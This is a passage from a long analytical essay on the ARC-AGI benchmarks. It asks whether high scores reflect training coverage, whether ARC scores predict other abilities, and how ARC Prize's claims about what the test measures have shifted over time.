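He also argued that declared priors are fairer than hidden ones. Ordinary intelligence tests rely on a good deal of knowledge without listing it. Because Chollet published his list, developers can build the same assumptions into their systems, and critics can check whether a task needs anything else. The list is incomplete, but it is easier to correct than if he had published none. One such check, switching from digits to symbols, revealed a dependence that nobody had declared, and ARC Prize could control for it by varying the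 notation.

Chollet also aimed for likeness to people, since he thought researchers should measure AI against human intelligence. His hope that an ARC solver could learn other tasks from a few demonstrations depends on this likeness too. Suppose someone corrects three dates in a spreadsheet and wants the computer to correct the rest. Many rules fit the three corrections, but the program has to find the one the person meant. If it picks another, it fails, however good its logic. Agreeing with people about which rule is natural is a large part of the skill for this kind of task.

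The strongest form of the objection also overstates how reliable human judgement is. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) reports that people who got a puzzle wrong often drew the same wrong grid. In the online experiment by Johnson and colleagues, people's mistakes kept objects intact more often than competition programs' mistakes did. So human priors sometimes lead many people to the same wrong answer, and the test doesn't simply reward whatever most people find natural. But if the popular wrong answers came from rules that fitted all the example pairs, the people who gave them lost credit, as o3 did, for disagreeing with one puzzle-maker.

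These replies defend ARC better as a test of human-like induction than as a test of reasoning in general. A low score is still hard to interpret, because a machine may have reasoned badly, misread the grid or applied a different rule. In 2023 this was a good reason not to conclude too much from GPT-4's failures. It doesn't cast doubt on GPT-6.2's 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, because a model can score that high only if its answers match the puzzle-makers' on nearly every task. But a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing has had ample opportunity to learn which rules people find natural, and Chollet's formula would give it less credit for a score that relied on that knowledge.

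## Do high scores reflect training coverage?

A model that has learned from human writing which rules people find natural may also have learned the test puzzles themselves, or thousands like them. Training coverage is the extent to which a system's training data contained tasks or rules like those in the test. The greater the coverage, the less we can infer from a correct answer about how well the system learns a rule from a few examples.

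The suspicion that ARC scores come from training coverage can mean any of four things, and a hidden test set protects against only one of them.

| What the training data contained | Example | Does hiding the test prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The test puzzles themselves | A company keeps the tasks that ARC Prize sends to its servers and trains on them | Yes, while the tasks stay hidden |
| The published puzzles | A model practises on Chollet's public training tasks, as the rules allow | No |
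| Invented puzzles of the same kind | A developer generates a million grid puzzles | No |
| The ideas behind the puzzles | A model reads code for rotating images and explanations of symmetry | No |

Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that the semi-private tasks could leak. But leaks can't be the main reason for high scores on ARC-AGI-2, because four teams scored above 85% in the 2026 competition with programs that ran offline on the private set.

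A model that does much better on public tasks than on hidden ones may have trained on the public ones. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that Poetiq noticed this gap in many models, and names training on public test items as the likely cause. On ARC-AGI-1, the gap could also arise because the public evaluation tasks seem to have been easier than the hidden ones from the start. ARC Prize matched the difficulty of ARC-AGI-2's sets, so a large gap there would be better evidence of training on public tasks.

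A test's labels can also give away clues. *BDH-CQ* (2026) checked for this by running a system on the ConceptARC puzzles twice, once with task names that revealed the concept and once with meaningless labels and the concepts mixed together. The system got 374 of the 480 test inputs right both times, so it wasn't relying on the names. This check can't show whether the system had seen the puzzles before, which is possible because ConceptARC has been public since 2023.

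### Filling the space with invented puzzles

ARC Prize's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple way for a developer to prepare a model for hidden puzzles:

1. Ask the model to invent puzzles of the same kind.
2. Have it solve them.
3. Keep the solutions that a reliable checker confirms.
4. Train the model on the reasoning behind those solutions, and repeat.

The loop can produce millions of puzzles. Each hidden puzzle is still new to the model, but if the model has practised on several similar ones, it has little left to learn from the demonstration pairs. ARC Prize believes something like this has happened with the first two versions of the test, whether or not anyone intended it.

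Invented puzzles cover less of a test when each puzzle combines more ideas. Suppose there are 200 basic ideas, such as mirroring a shape or counting holes. They form 19,900 pairs, so a million invented puzzles could include every pair about 50 times. But there are about 2.5 billion ways to choose five of the ideas, and a million puzzles would cover at most 0.04% of them. A model trained on these puzzles would have practiced every idea in a five-idea test puzzle, but almost certainly not all five together. It would still have to work out how to combine them, which is part of what ARC-AGI-2 was supposed to test.

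The number of invented puzzles is a poor guide to coverage. Nguyen and Trinh generated almost 96,000 without improving NVARC's score, and their comparison with the real tasks suggests a reason. No output in their puzzles contains a colour missing from the input, whereas 30.2% of outputs in ARC-AGI-2's training set and 12.1% in its public evaluation set do. Their puzzles therefore gave NVARC no practice at, say, drawing a green outline in a grid with no green in it.

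### The claim that reasoning depends on knowledge

Chollet and colleagues made a broader claim in their January 2026 report on the previous year's competition. They argued that AI systems can reliably automate a type of task, without new science, if the model's original training data covers the necessary knowledge and the task provides feedback that shows whether an answer is right. They also said that the models' reasoning is tied to their knowledge in a way that human reasoning is not. As evidence, they cited progress on ARC-AGI-2, a gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and a perfect result in a university programming contest.

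Chollet and colleagues say that reasoning models have some fluid intelligence and can adapt to tasks a certain distance from what they know. They aren't accusing the models of memorizing answers. They think this ability to adapt is why hidden tasks protect a test less well than they used to. If the hidden tasks closely resemble the public ones, a model that knows the public ones needs to adapt only a little. They call this a new form of overfitting (learning the training examples too closely) and say they can't measure how much it has raised scores.

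There is little evidence for the broader claim. Success in three well-covered fields shows that coverage and success occur together, but it doesn't show that a model needs coverage to succeed. To show that, researchers would need to find that models fail in poorly covered fields, and they would have to measure coverage without looking at the scores. Otherwise, anyone can explain a success afterwards by saying that the training data must have covered it.

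ARC-AGI-3 seemed at first to provide the failures. In the spring of 2026, ARC Prize measured GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18% on the hidden games. But by November the best score was 100%. The rise could mean either that developers had trained their models on similar games by then or that the models had become able to manage without such training.

The contrast with people is also overstated. Nobody can continue the series a, d, g, j without knowing the alphabet. Chollet and colleagues can more easily defend the claim that people can solve a new problem with less knowledge closely related to it than models need.

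### The colour code

Their most specific evidence is a line that Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote while solving a puzzle: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC Prize had given the model grids of digits, with instructions that mentioned neither ARC nor colours. ARC displays 3 as green and 6 as magenta (the pink of the earlier examples). ARC Prize (2025) concluded that ARC data must be well enough represented in the model's training for it to recognize the format from the digits alone.

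The model is unlikely to have matched the colours by chance. If it had known ARC's ten colours but guessed which digit went with which, it would have got both 3 and 6 right about once in 90 tries. It also probably didn't take them from another colour code. In the usual numbering of computer terminal colours, 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan, and in the resistor colour code they are orange and blue.

So the model had very probably learned something about ARC, but that could have happened in several ways. The puzzles have been public since 2019, along with software that displays them using a specified colour for each digit. Many people have written about the tasks using the names of the colours. Researchers have also published the instructions they give to models. Land's describe each cell as "an integer 0-9 representing a color", but don't specify which colour each digit represents. A model could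 learn the colour code from such pages without practising on any puzzles, much as someone can know that N stands for a knight in chess notation without playing chess well. If Google did train the model on the public tasks, the rules allowed it.

Knowing the code also gives a solver no direct help. *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2025) points out that the display colours are arbitrary and that no task depends on facts about colours, such as red and yellow making orange. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a small network designed to treat all ten colours alike, so it can't use the code. The network did about as well as the Tiny Recursive Model on both versions of the grid puzzles. The line from Gemini is therefore good evidence that the model had been exposed to ARC, but it doesn't show how many of the model's correct answers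 depended on that exposure.

Changing the notation comes closer to measuring this. When Beger and colleagues replaced the digits in the grid puzzles with other symbols, GPT-5.2 lost about a sixth of its score on the older tasks and a third on the newer ones. If the model had mainly relied on memorized puzzles, one might expect a larger proportional loss on the older tasks, which had been public for six years. So Beger and colleagues may be right that the model had adapted to the notation, or digits may simply be easier for a language model to process than a grid full of punctuation marks.

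### The argument over shuffled alphabets

In 2023 and 2024, researchers had already argued about a similar experiment that used letters instead of grids. For example, if a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. The psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 students on most types of problem, and concluded that the model had developed a general ability to reason by analogy.

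Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 might have seen such problems in training, since several web pages discuss them. When they asked ChatGPT for examples, it gave some, but they considered this only circumstantial evidence because ChatGPT was trained on more data than GPT-3. They argued that anyone who claims that a model can reason about entirely new problems needs evidence that neither the problems nor variations on them were in its training data. They admitted that this is nearly impossible to confirm, even with access to the data.

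So they changed the problems instead, giving GPT-3 and 121 students a made-up alphabet that begins x y l k w b f z t n j r q a and making the rule move two letters along instead of one. If x y l k changes to x y l b, then t n j r should change to t n j a, because a comes two places after r. GPT-3 got less than 10% right on four of the six types of problem. It did about as well as before on the other two, removing a repeated letter and sorting, which don't require finding a letter that is missing from the problem. Webb had predicted that the changes would make the problems much harder for people too, but the students did about as well as on the originals.

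Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that a shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy. To find the letter two places after r, a solver has to locate r in an unfamiliar list and count along it, and language models were known to count badly. They let GPT-4 write and run code, which it used only to look up the positions of letters. It then did about as well as people, but without code it did significantly worse. Its mistakes were also similar to people's. 46% came from following a different rule that also fitted the example, compared with 39% of human mistakes in an earlier study.

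Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, then made the models' errors harder to explain as difficulty with counting. Besides shuffled alphabets, they used digit matrices, a text version of Raven's test that Webb and colleagues had invented for their original study. They altered the matrices by moving the blank cell away from the bottom right corner or by replacing the digits with symbols.

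| | Original | Blank cell moved | Symbols instead of digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

Moving the blank doesn't change the rule or require counting, and GPT-4 could locate the blank in all nine positions. But its score fell by 33 points when the blank moved. A matrix with the last cell missing can be completed by continuing the text, which is what language models are trained to do, so GPT-4 may have depended on that format. The symbols made almost no difference, which suggests that it wasn't recalling particular matrices. GPT-3 can't have memorized the matrices before Webb and colleagues' first study either, because they had only just invented them.

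The critics were right that GPT-3 and GPT-4 relied heavily on familiar formats, but the other side was right that a score can fall after an alteration for reasons unrelated to inferring rules. A good experiment therefore also measures whether the solver can handle the alteration in isolation and whether people find the altered problems harder. Lewis and Mitchell measured both, but they didn't test models that reason at length before answering, so their results can't be applied directly to the models that later solved ARC.

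### New puzzles for newer models

Researchers can test for coverage by altering the notation, as Beger and colleagues did with GPT-5.2, by changing familiar rules, or by making new puzzles. *MatheMagic* (2025) changed the usual rules of mathematics problems and also tested whether practice on such problems teaches a model to infer new rules. After training on eight altered rules, the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B did not carry the skill over to a ninth. Practice on invented puzzles therefore may not produce a general ability, but eight rules are very few and much larger models may learn differently.

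On grid puzzles, scores fall most when the tasks are new. In *PotARCin*, Beger and colleagues made 50 new tasks by hand and gave them to five models from early 2026, along with Chollet's 400 public training tasks. Each model had one attempt at each task.

| Model | Public training tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 31% |
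| MiniMax M2.5 | 73% | 24% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63% | 17% |

This is weaker evidence than it first appears that the models had learned the public tasks, because the new tasks are also harder. Beger and colleagues judged their difficulty to be somewhere between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but didn't run a proper study with people. Two or three team members tried each task, and the team kept it if at least one of them solved it. The models also ran at low reasoning effort, which matters more on hard puzzles.

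Practice alone doesn't explain the differences between the models either. Anthropic has reported training Claude Opus 4.6 on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, yet its score fell the least, by 24 points, while GPT-5.4's fell by 53. Claude used far more tokens than the others on the new tasks, so part of its advantage probably came from longer reasoning.

When the models in the study had to invent a new example of a rule, some of their examples exactly matched ones in a public collection of computer-generated ARC pairs. Leaving these out lowered the models' success rates by 3.4 to 7.6 points. The models may have remembered the matching examples, but they also tended to invent the simplest example that would pass, and simple examples are more likely to match by chance.

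Mondorf and colleagues found a similar fall with their 1,600 new puzzles. Eight open-weight reasoning models averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC puzzles and 31% on the new ones. The researchers say they can't rule out that the models had trained on the originals. But the models ranked in much the same order on both sets, as one would expect if the new puzzles were simply harder. The new puzzles also present some concepts differently. For counting, the original puzzles usually show the answer as a separate bar, while the new ones draw coloured stripes over the input grid. The researchers think the stripes may be more complex and less common in training data.

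Neither study gave the old and new puzzles to comparable groups of people, so there is no way to tell how much of the 23-point or 53-point fall came from unfamiliarity and how much from difficulty. If people had scored the same on both sets, there would be a strong case that high scores reflect training coverage.

Mondorf and colleagues also recorded the models' internal activity on the new puzzles, just after the last demonstration pair, and measured how similar it was between puzzles. In the middle layers of Qwen3.5-27B, two puzzles that needed the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, produced more similar activity than two that needed different operations 73.4% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The figure was still 71.6% when they compared only puzzles that looked alike. So the model seems to have general representations of operations that it can apply to puzzles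 it hasn't seen. This suggests broad knowledge of the relevant ideas rather than remembered answers, although the experiment doesn't show that the model uses these representations to solve the puzzles.

### Why each new version starts near zero

Critics find the test's history more persuasive than any single experiment. Models were close to solving ARC-AGI-1 when ARC-AGI-2 appeared, and they scored below 10% on the new version. They had made substantial progress on ARC-AGI-2 when ARC-AGI-3 appeared, and they scored below 1% on that. Each time, scores climbed close to 100% once developers knew what the tasks looked like. Critics argue that if the models had learned to infer new rules, their scores should not have dropped so far with each new version.

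Some of this pattern would appear even without targeted training, because ARC Prize designs each version around what current models can't do. If today's best model can solve 80% of a huge pool of possible puzzles, it would score zero on a test made only from the other 20%. If next year's model still solves those it could before and also half of the rest, it would solve 90% of the pool and score 50% on the test. When it reaches 98% of the pool, its score would be 90%. Steady general improvement can therefore look like a collapse in scores followed by a sudden recovery.

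This calculation doesn't rule out targeted training, and ARC Prize took precautions against it in ARC-AGI-3. That version has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, whereas ARC-AGI-2 has roughly ten public tasks for every private one. The hidden games are also designed to work differently from the public ones. Practice on the public games should therefore help less. *ARC-AGI-3* also warns against systems prepared for this type of game in general, for example by training on many generated lookalikes. ARC Prize wants to keep such systems off its official leaderboard, but it can't inspect a commercial model's training data to identify them.

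Defenders of the scores reply that in machine learning, generalization normally means success on tasks a model has never seen. The private tasks meet that standard. Chollet's is stricter, because he wanted tasks that were new to the developers as well as to the system. Each version of ARC meets his standard less well over time, because developers learn the format and can prepare for it even if they never see a hidden task.

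The defenders also argue that people, too, come to a puzzle with years of relevant experience, so it would be unfair to discount everything a model learned in training but nothing that a person learned or inherited. Webb and colleagues note that people's ability to reason by analogy varies enormously with their expertise in a subject. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) adds that even a five-year-old has "a 500-million-year evolutionary head start in visual processing".

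That is a good reason not to dismiss a score just because the model had relevant experience, but some experience is closer to the test than others. People learn in childhood that objects can move and block one another, but they don't practise on a million puzzles in which three pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule. A model trained on such puzzles has less to work out than a person does, even if both are seeing a particular puzzle for the first time.

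### What it would take to measure coverage

Chollet's formula is meant to deal with this problem by dividing by priors and experience. But outsiders can't estimate either quantity for a commercial model, because they have neither its training data nor its weights. If the two invented systems whose ratings differed by a factor of fourteen were commercial models, outsiders would see only that both had solved the puzzle.

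There is a more practical measure for anyone who can train the model. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates a definition of counterfactual memorization, which compares models trained with and without a particular example:

Memorization of x = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

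If models that trained on a puzzle solve it 90% of the time and similar models that didn't train on it solve it 60% of the time, the memorization of that puzzle is 0.3. A developer could make the same comparison for a whole category of training data by leaving out every ARC-like puzzle, public or invented, and measuring how far the score falls. ARC Prize made a small comparison of this kind with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, but had none for o3.

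Repeating the entire training of a leading model would be extremely expensive. A developer could instead take a model that has finished its general training and give two copies the later reasoning training, one with grid puzzles and one without. ARC Prize could then test both copies on hidden tasks. The difference in their scores would show how much targeted practice contributes, but not the effect of any puzzles in the general training data.

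Broad knowledge is much harder to remove. There is no clear way to train a model on human writing while leaving out everything about symmetry, counting and containment, and a model without those ideas would have fewer priors than the people it is meant to be compared with. Full disclosure of the training data could show whether a developer had trained a model for the test, but someone would still have to decide how much of this broad knowledge to count against the model. In Chollet's formula, that depends on the choice of reference language, so people could still disagree about how much of the remaining score to call intelligence.

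## Do the scores tell us anything about ability elsewhere?

Outsiders can't see how much of a commercial model's ARC score comes from its training data, but they can check whether models with high scores are also good at other things. Psychologists have long relied on this kind of check. Employers ask applicants to complete a matrix of diamonds and triangles only because they expect the scores to correlate with something useful. Chollet admitted in 2019 that nobody had yet shown such a correlation for ARC.

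A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, takes the idea from a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl and applies it to AI. Scores on a valid test of general ability should agree with other measures of general ability and predict how well the test-taker will do at new work.

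### Why a matrix can predict a career

Scores on human intelligence tests help predict both performance on other mental tests and outcomes outside testing. Krakauer (2026) summarizes more than a century of results in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. A single number per person, a measure of Spearman's g, usually accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores on a set of mental tests. This number is a weighted sum of the person's test results, with the weights chosen to capture as much of the variation as possible. When psychologists calculate it from two separate sets of tests, the results correlate above 0.95. It also predicts education, health and performance at work.

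Matrix puzzles can be useful in hiring even if they don't resemble the work, because scores on them correlate with job performance. That correlation is specific to a population, in this case people with similar brains who mostly haven't practised on matrices. An applicant who had memorized the answers would get a high score and be no better at the job.

Psychologists still disagree about why the correlation exists. Krakauer distinguishes between g as a statistical summary and g as a real capacity that causes people to do well. Tests could also correlate because they draw on overlapping skills, or because developing one ability in childhood makes it easier to develop others. An employer can ignore this dispute as long as new applicants are like the previous ones, but it matters when a machine takes the same test, because the machine may lack whatever links the abilities in people.

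Language models are also an unusual population in which to study correlations between tests, because developers design each one to improve on the last, train them on much of the same text and aim for high scores on well-known tests. Among children aged five to 15, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Two AI benchmarks could similarly correlate just because newer models do better on both. The *ADELE technical blog* adds that machines may need a different range of tests from people, just as children need different tests from adults.

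### Is there a general factor in AI scores?

Researchers have repeatedly looked for a single factor that explains much of the variation in models' scores across different tests, and they usually find one. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation. Krakauer found 90% for 19 models on five tests of general knowledge, mathematics, coding and science, and cites an earlier study of 591 models that found about 66%. All three figures are higher than the usual figure for humans.

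Krakauer also tested the shoe-size explanation by working out how quickly scores on each test had risen and comparing each model's scores with those expected for its release date. The factor then explained 77% instead of 90%. Progress over time therefore accounts for some of the agreement between tests, but a model that scores well for its release date on one test still tends to do so on the others.

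Model size is another possible explanation. Kearns studied results from a public leaderboard and concluded that the general factor was largely a proxy for the number of parameters in a model. When he built a statistical model that accounted for size separately, the dominant factor disappeared. The factor can still help predict performance, since bigger models were better at many things, but it would be a mistake to read it as a measure of how efficiently a model learns. Chollet's complaint was that developers can raise a model's skill by training it more, and if they had done so, we would expect to see a factor that tracks the scale of training.

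It's less clear whether the factor is breaking up as models specialize. Krakauer thinks it is, because it explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024 but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The second figure comes from four models, which is far too few. He also finds that the differences left after subtracting the general factor are mostly negatively correlated, with an average of −0.24. But the expected average is about −1/4 whether or not any model has specialized. If five tests count about equally towards the factor, each model's remaining differences must add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its own level on one test must be below it on another. The pattern of the correlations is more informative. Differences in competition mathematics tended to rise and fall with those in graduate-level science, and differences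 in coding with those in school arithmetic.

*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) notes that other studies have found three factors, or one factor with leftover correlations between similar tests. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research group Epoch AI, found one large factor that accounts for about half the variation and a second, smaller one. The smaller factor separates out models that are good at long computer tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude.

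Epoch AI describes two worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at everything, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In the "contingent" world, many unrelated abilities rise together because customers want them all and developers work on them all. A high ARC score would suggest that a model will do well on an untried task if the deep world is the real one, but in the contingent world it would show only that developers had worked on puzzles. Epoch AI regards Claude's profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

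Epoch AI suggests testing this with an unusual benchmark that no model has trained for. ARC-AGI-3 came close to that when it was released in March 2026, and the best leading model scored 0.5%. This looks like the contingent world, because strong performance on other benchmarks had helped so little. But with every score close to zero, nobody can tell whether the models that do better on other benchmarks also do better on this one.

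### How ARC scores line up with others

Many of the studies leave out Chollet's puzzles. The "ARC" among Krakauer's benchmarks is an unrelated set of school science questions. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 among the 59 tests that feed its general index, so Epoch AI evidently thinks they share something with the rest. According to its *Benchmark correlations*, a typical pair of benchmarks ranks models similarly, with a median correlation of 0.73, and still 0.68 for pairs from different fields. Epoch AI warns that including models released years apart inflates these correlations, because a model from 2019 will score lower than one from 2025 on practically any test.

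A single scale cannot correctly rank people and models together, because people tend to find ARC much easier than graduate-level science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) therefore uses four scales. One, called fluid intelligence, consists mainly of ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT, a test of simple visual physics. The others cover scientific knowledge, long computer tasks and older question-answering tests. Four scales predicted held-out scores much better than one did.

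This supports ARC Prize's view that the puzzles measure something that science exams miss. I wouldn't put much weight on the label, though. Two of the three tests that define the scale are versions of the same test, so I'd expect their scores to correlate. Also, only 6% of the possible scores existed, and until the researchers added assumptions (for example, that experts are at least as good as average people at everything), repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of scales. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the best models at the start of September below the average person on fluid intelligence, even though several models had by then scored about 90% on ARC-AGI-2, where published human averages range from 60% to 75%.

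Models that do better on ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles usually do better on ARC-AGI-3's games. ARC Prize's results page lists 19 entries with scores on both, and their rank correlation is about 0.89. Among the eight entries below 80% on ARC-AGI-2, however, the correlation is only about 0.48, so much of the overall correlation comes from the gap between the leading models and the rest.

Even when rankings on two tests correlate, models with similar scores on one can also have very different scores on the other. GPT-5.6 had 92.5% on the puzzles and 7.8% on the games, while Gemini 4 Argon had 91.3% and 97.5%. The harness explains part of this difference, and it can even reverse the order of two models. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3% with the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads when each model has its developer's memory features. Someone using ARC-AGI-3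 to choose a model for a job would first have to decide which of these conditions resembles the job.

Comparing scores on existing benchmarks can show whether the tests agree, but not whether ARC scores predict how well a model learns new work. To check that, researchers would need to give models of similar age and size work that none had trained for, and see whether those with higher ARC scores learned it from fewer examples.

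### A high score without other abilities

Claude Opus 4.5, a model that can write software and discuss tax law, scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2's semi-private tasks in late 2025. A year later, the 76-million-parameter network from the 2026 competition came within two points of that score on the same tasks. Small networks of this type only take in and produce coloured grids, so they can't read or write text.

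A system can get a moderately good ARC score without being good at anything else. ARC scores correlate with other abilities among language models, but that correlation doesn't extend to a network built for the test, just as the correlation between IQ scores and other abilities among people didn't extend to Sanghi and Dowe's IQ program. The ARC score predicts other abilities only if we already know that the system is a general-purpose model, and knowing that is more informative than the score.

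Chollet's defenders can answer that his formula rates the training procedure, not the finished network. Nobody would expect a chess program to write essays, so perhaps the question is whether the same training procedure can learn other tasks. Vakde, for instance, cares about how little data his method needs, and says the benchmark is still unsolved for that purpose if one ignores language models and systems trained on large numbers of invented puzzles. Case and Danger have gone further. They adapted AlexNot, their solver with no neural network, and the new version rediscovers known equations in physics, the life sciences and business from a few noisy measurements.

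This is a reasonable defence, but it changes the claim. The designers had to rebuild AlexNot for its new job, so the methods carried over with human help and the system didn't pick up the job by itself. The evidence from the small networks is also limited, because the 76-million-parameter network scores about 60 points below GPT-6.2, and those last 60 points may require much broader ability than the first 36.

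### A famous proof and a score of 7.8%

By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, according to OpenAI, even though it scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The conjecture dates from the 1970s and concerns networks of points joined by lines. It says that if a network stays connected whenever any one line is removed, then it has a collection of loops that together run along every line exactly twice. In a cube, the outlines of the six faces form such a collection, since every edge belongs to two faces. Mathematicians had failed for about half a century to prove the conjecture for all such networks.

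Success on ARC-AGI-3, as ARC Prize then ran it, was therefore not *necessary* for original work in mathematics or for doing well at other games. OpenAI points out that the model had finished Pokémon FireRed and won a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. Pokémon is a poor comparison because the internet is full of guides to it. Slay the Spire 2 is a better one, though it is a sequel to a popular game. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called the ARC result "scandalously bad and scandalously good", and it was about five times the previous best.

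GPT-5.6's trouble with the games doesn't show that inferring the rules of an unfamiliar game and proving theorems are separate abilities. The model scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, so it was not bad at inferring rules in general. Much of its trouble came from the harness, since its score on the public games nearly tripled once OpenAI restored its memory. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026), Zeng, Wang and colleagues got 95.35% from the same model on the same games with their Schema harness, although they reran the games that had gone badly and kept the better score.

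The July result is therefore weaker evidence of two separate abilities than it seemed, but it also makes low scores harder to interpret, because a model that had the ability, or most of it, scored as though it didn't. The small networks scored fairly well without being good at anything else, and GPT-5.6 scored terribly despite being very good at other things. Neither case rules out a useful correlation across ordinary models, just as one brilliant but unhealthy person doesn't disprove the link between intelligence test scores and health.

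ARC-AGI-3 may still test something that general intelligence requires. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A mathematician who really couldn't learn a simple game would not meet that definition, even if they wrote excellent proofs.

ARC Prize has since linked the games more closely to mathematics. Faisal reports that it cited two later results, OpenAI's proof concerning the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge and Claude. ARC Prize thinks these depended on the same abilities as the games: finding goals, planning, remembering and exploring. Scores on the games rose sharply a couple of months before the Riemann proof, but the cycle double cover proof came when the best score was still under 8%. The order of events therefore doesn't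 favour ARC Prize's account unless the harness explains that low score.

### What ARC's makers have claimed

Whether these cases count against the test depends on what its makers say it measures, and their wording has varied.

| Date | Source | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Chollet | ARC can measure "a human-like form of general fluid intelligence" |
| December 2024 | Chollet, quoted by Willison | Passing the test "does not equate to achieving AGI" |
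| March 2025 | ARC Prize | The first version caught the moment when AI "moved beyond pure memorization" |
| 2025 | ARC Prize | The test "measures general intelligence through skill acquisition efficiency" |
| January 2026 | Chollet and colleagues | It measures "a core aspect of intelligence" |
| March 2026 | ARC Prize | The aim is "to measure the gap between human intelligence and AI" |
| September 2026 | ARC Prize | The series measures the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI |

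Critics accuse Chollet of unfairly changing his standard. In 2019 he offered a way to compare the general intelligence of people and machines. When o3 did well, he said that passing wasn't enough and that a harder version was coming. To the critics, this is like calling chess the test of true intelligence until a computer wins, and then switching to Go.

Chollet and his colleagues reply that they never promised that a solved benchmark would mean AGI, and that they always planned new versions. Work on ARC-AGI-2 began in 2021, three years before o3, which supports the second claim. ARC Prize also issued its warning about perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 at the launch, well before any model got one. According to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), Mike Knoop, who founded ARC Prize with Chollet, said the same month that it would release a version every year up to the fifth, each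 aimed at the largest remaining gap between people and AI. In January 2025 Chollet described the first version as the most basic test of fluid intelligence he could devise. He thought a system that failed it could hardly adapt to anything new, but that passing showed only that a system had some fluid intelligence.

I think the charge is fair to the grand statements about ARC but not to the modest ones, which have appeared alongside them for years. ARC Prize's overview of the series still calls it "the only AI benchmark that measures our progress towards general intelligence". If that were right, we should be able to judge roughly how far along we are from a score of 98.5% or 100%. A test that works as Chollet described in 2025 is more like the eye test for a driving licence, which can show that someone shouldn't drive but can't show that they know how to. That is a respectable purpose for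 a test, though GPT-5.6's 7.8% shows that even the failures need careful checking.

When ARC Prize previewed ARC-AGI-3, it wrote, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI," according to The Decoder's *New ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows that humans still outperform LLMs*. This newer wording makes closing the gap necessary for AGI but leaves open whether it would be sufficient, so later versions of the test don't contradict earlier ones. But if each version consists of the tasks that machines currently do worst on, the scores on successive versions aren't on one scale. Even if machines went from 0% to 100% on three versions in a row, we couldn't tell from those scores how much their general ability had grown or how much further it had to go.

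Using ARC both to measure research and to steer it creates a further difficulty. In *The biggest mistake in AI research*, Hackett cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop working once people aim for it. ARC Prize calls its benchmarks "a driving force for AI research" and pays large prizes for high scores. The more it succeeds in driving research, the more developers will find ways to raise the score without improving anything else, and the less we can trust any correlation from earlier years. Chollet seems aware of this. He told Fast Company Middle East that solving ARC-AGI-3 takes "the ingredients of human intelligence but on a very small scale", provided that nobody uses brute force or trains on millions of games. Outsiders usually can't check whether a system was trained that way.

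### ARC-AGI-4 and invention

Faisal reports that ARC Prize hopes to launch the next version, ARC-AGI-4, in the first quarter of 2027. Its tasks are supposed to require creating new ideas instead of finding rules or applying known ideas. ARC Prize calls the difference between people and AI in this ability the "invention gap". In September ARC Prize said it was considering how to evaluate "open-ended innovation" and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems.

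In all three existing versions of ARC, a designer chose a rule and the solver has to work it out. ARC Prize describes the ARC-AGI-3 games as closed-ended, with fixed mechanics and goals, and says that they don't represent the complexity of the real world. Invention is different because there is no hidden rule to find. Someone designing a better bicycle lock, for example, has to notice what is wrong with the old ones, decide what would count as better and think of something that isn't in any set of examples.

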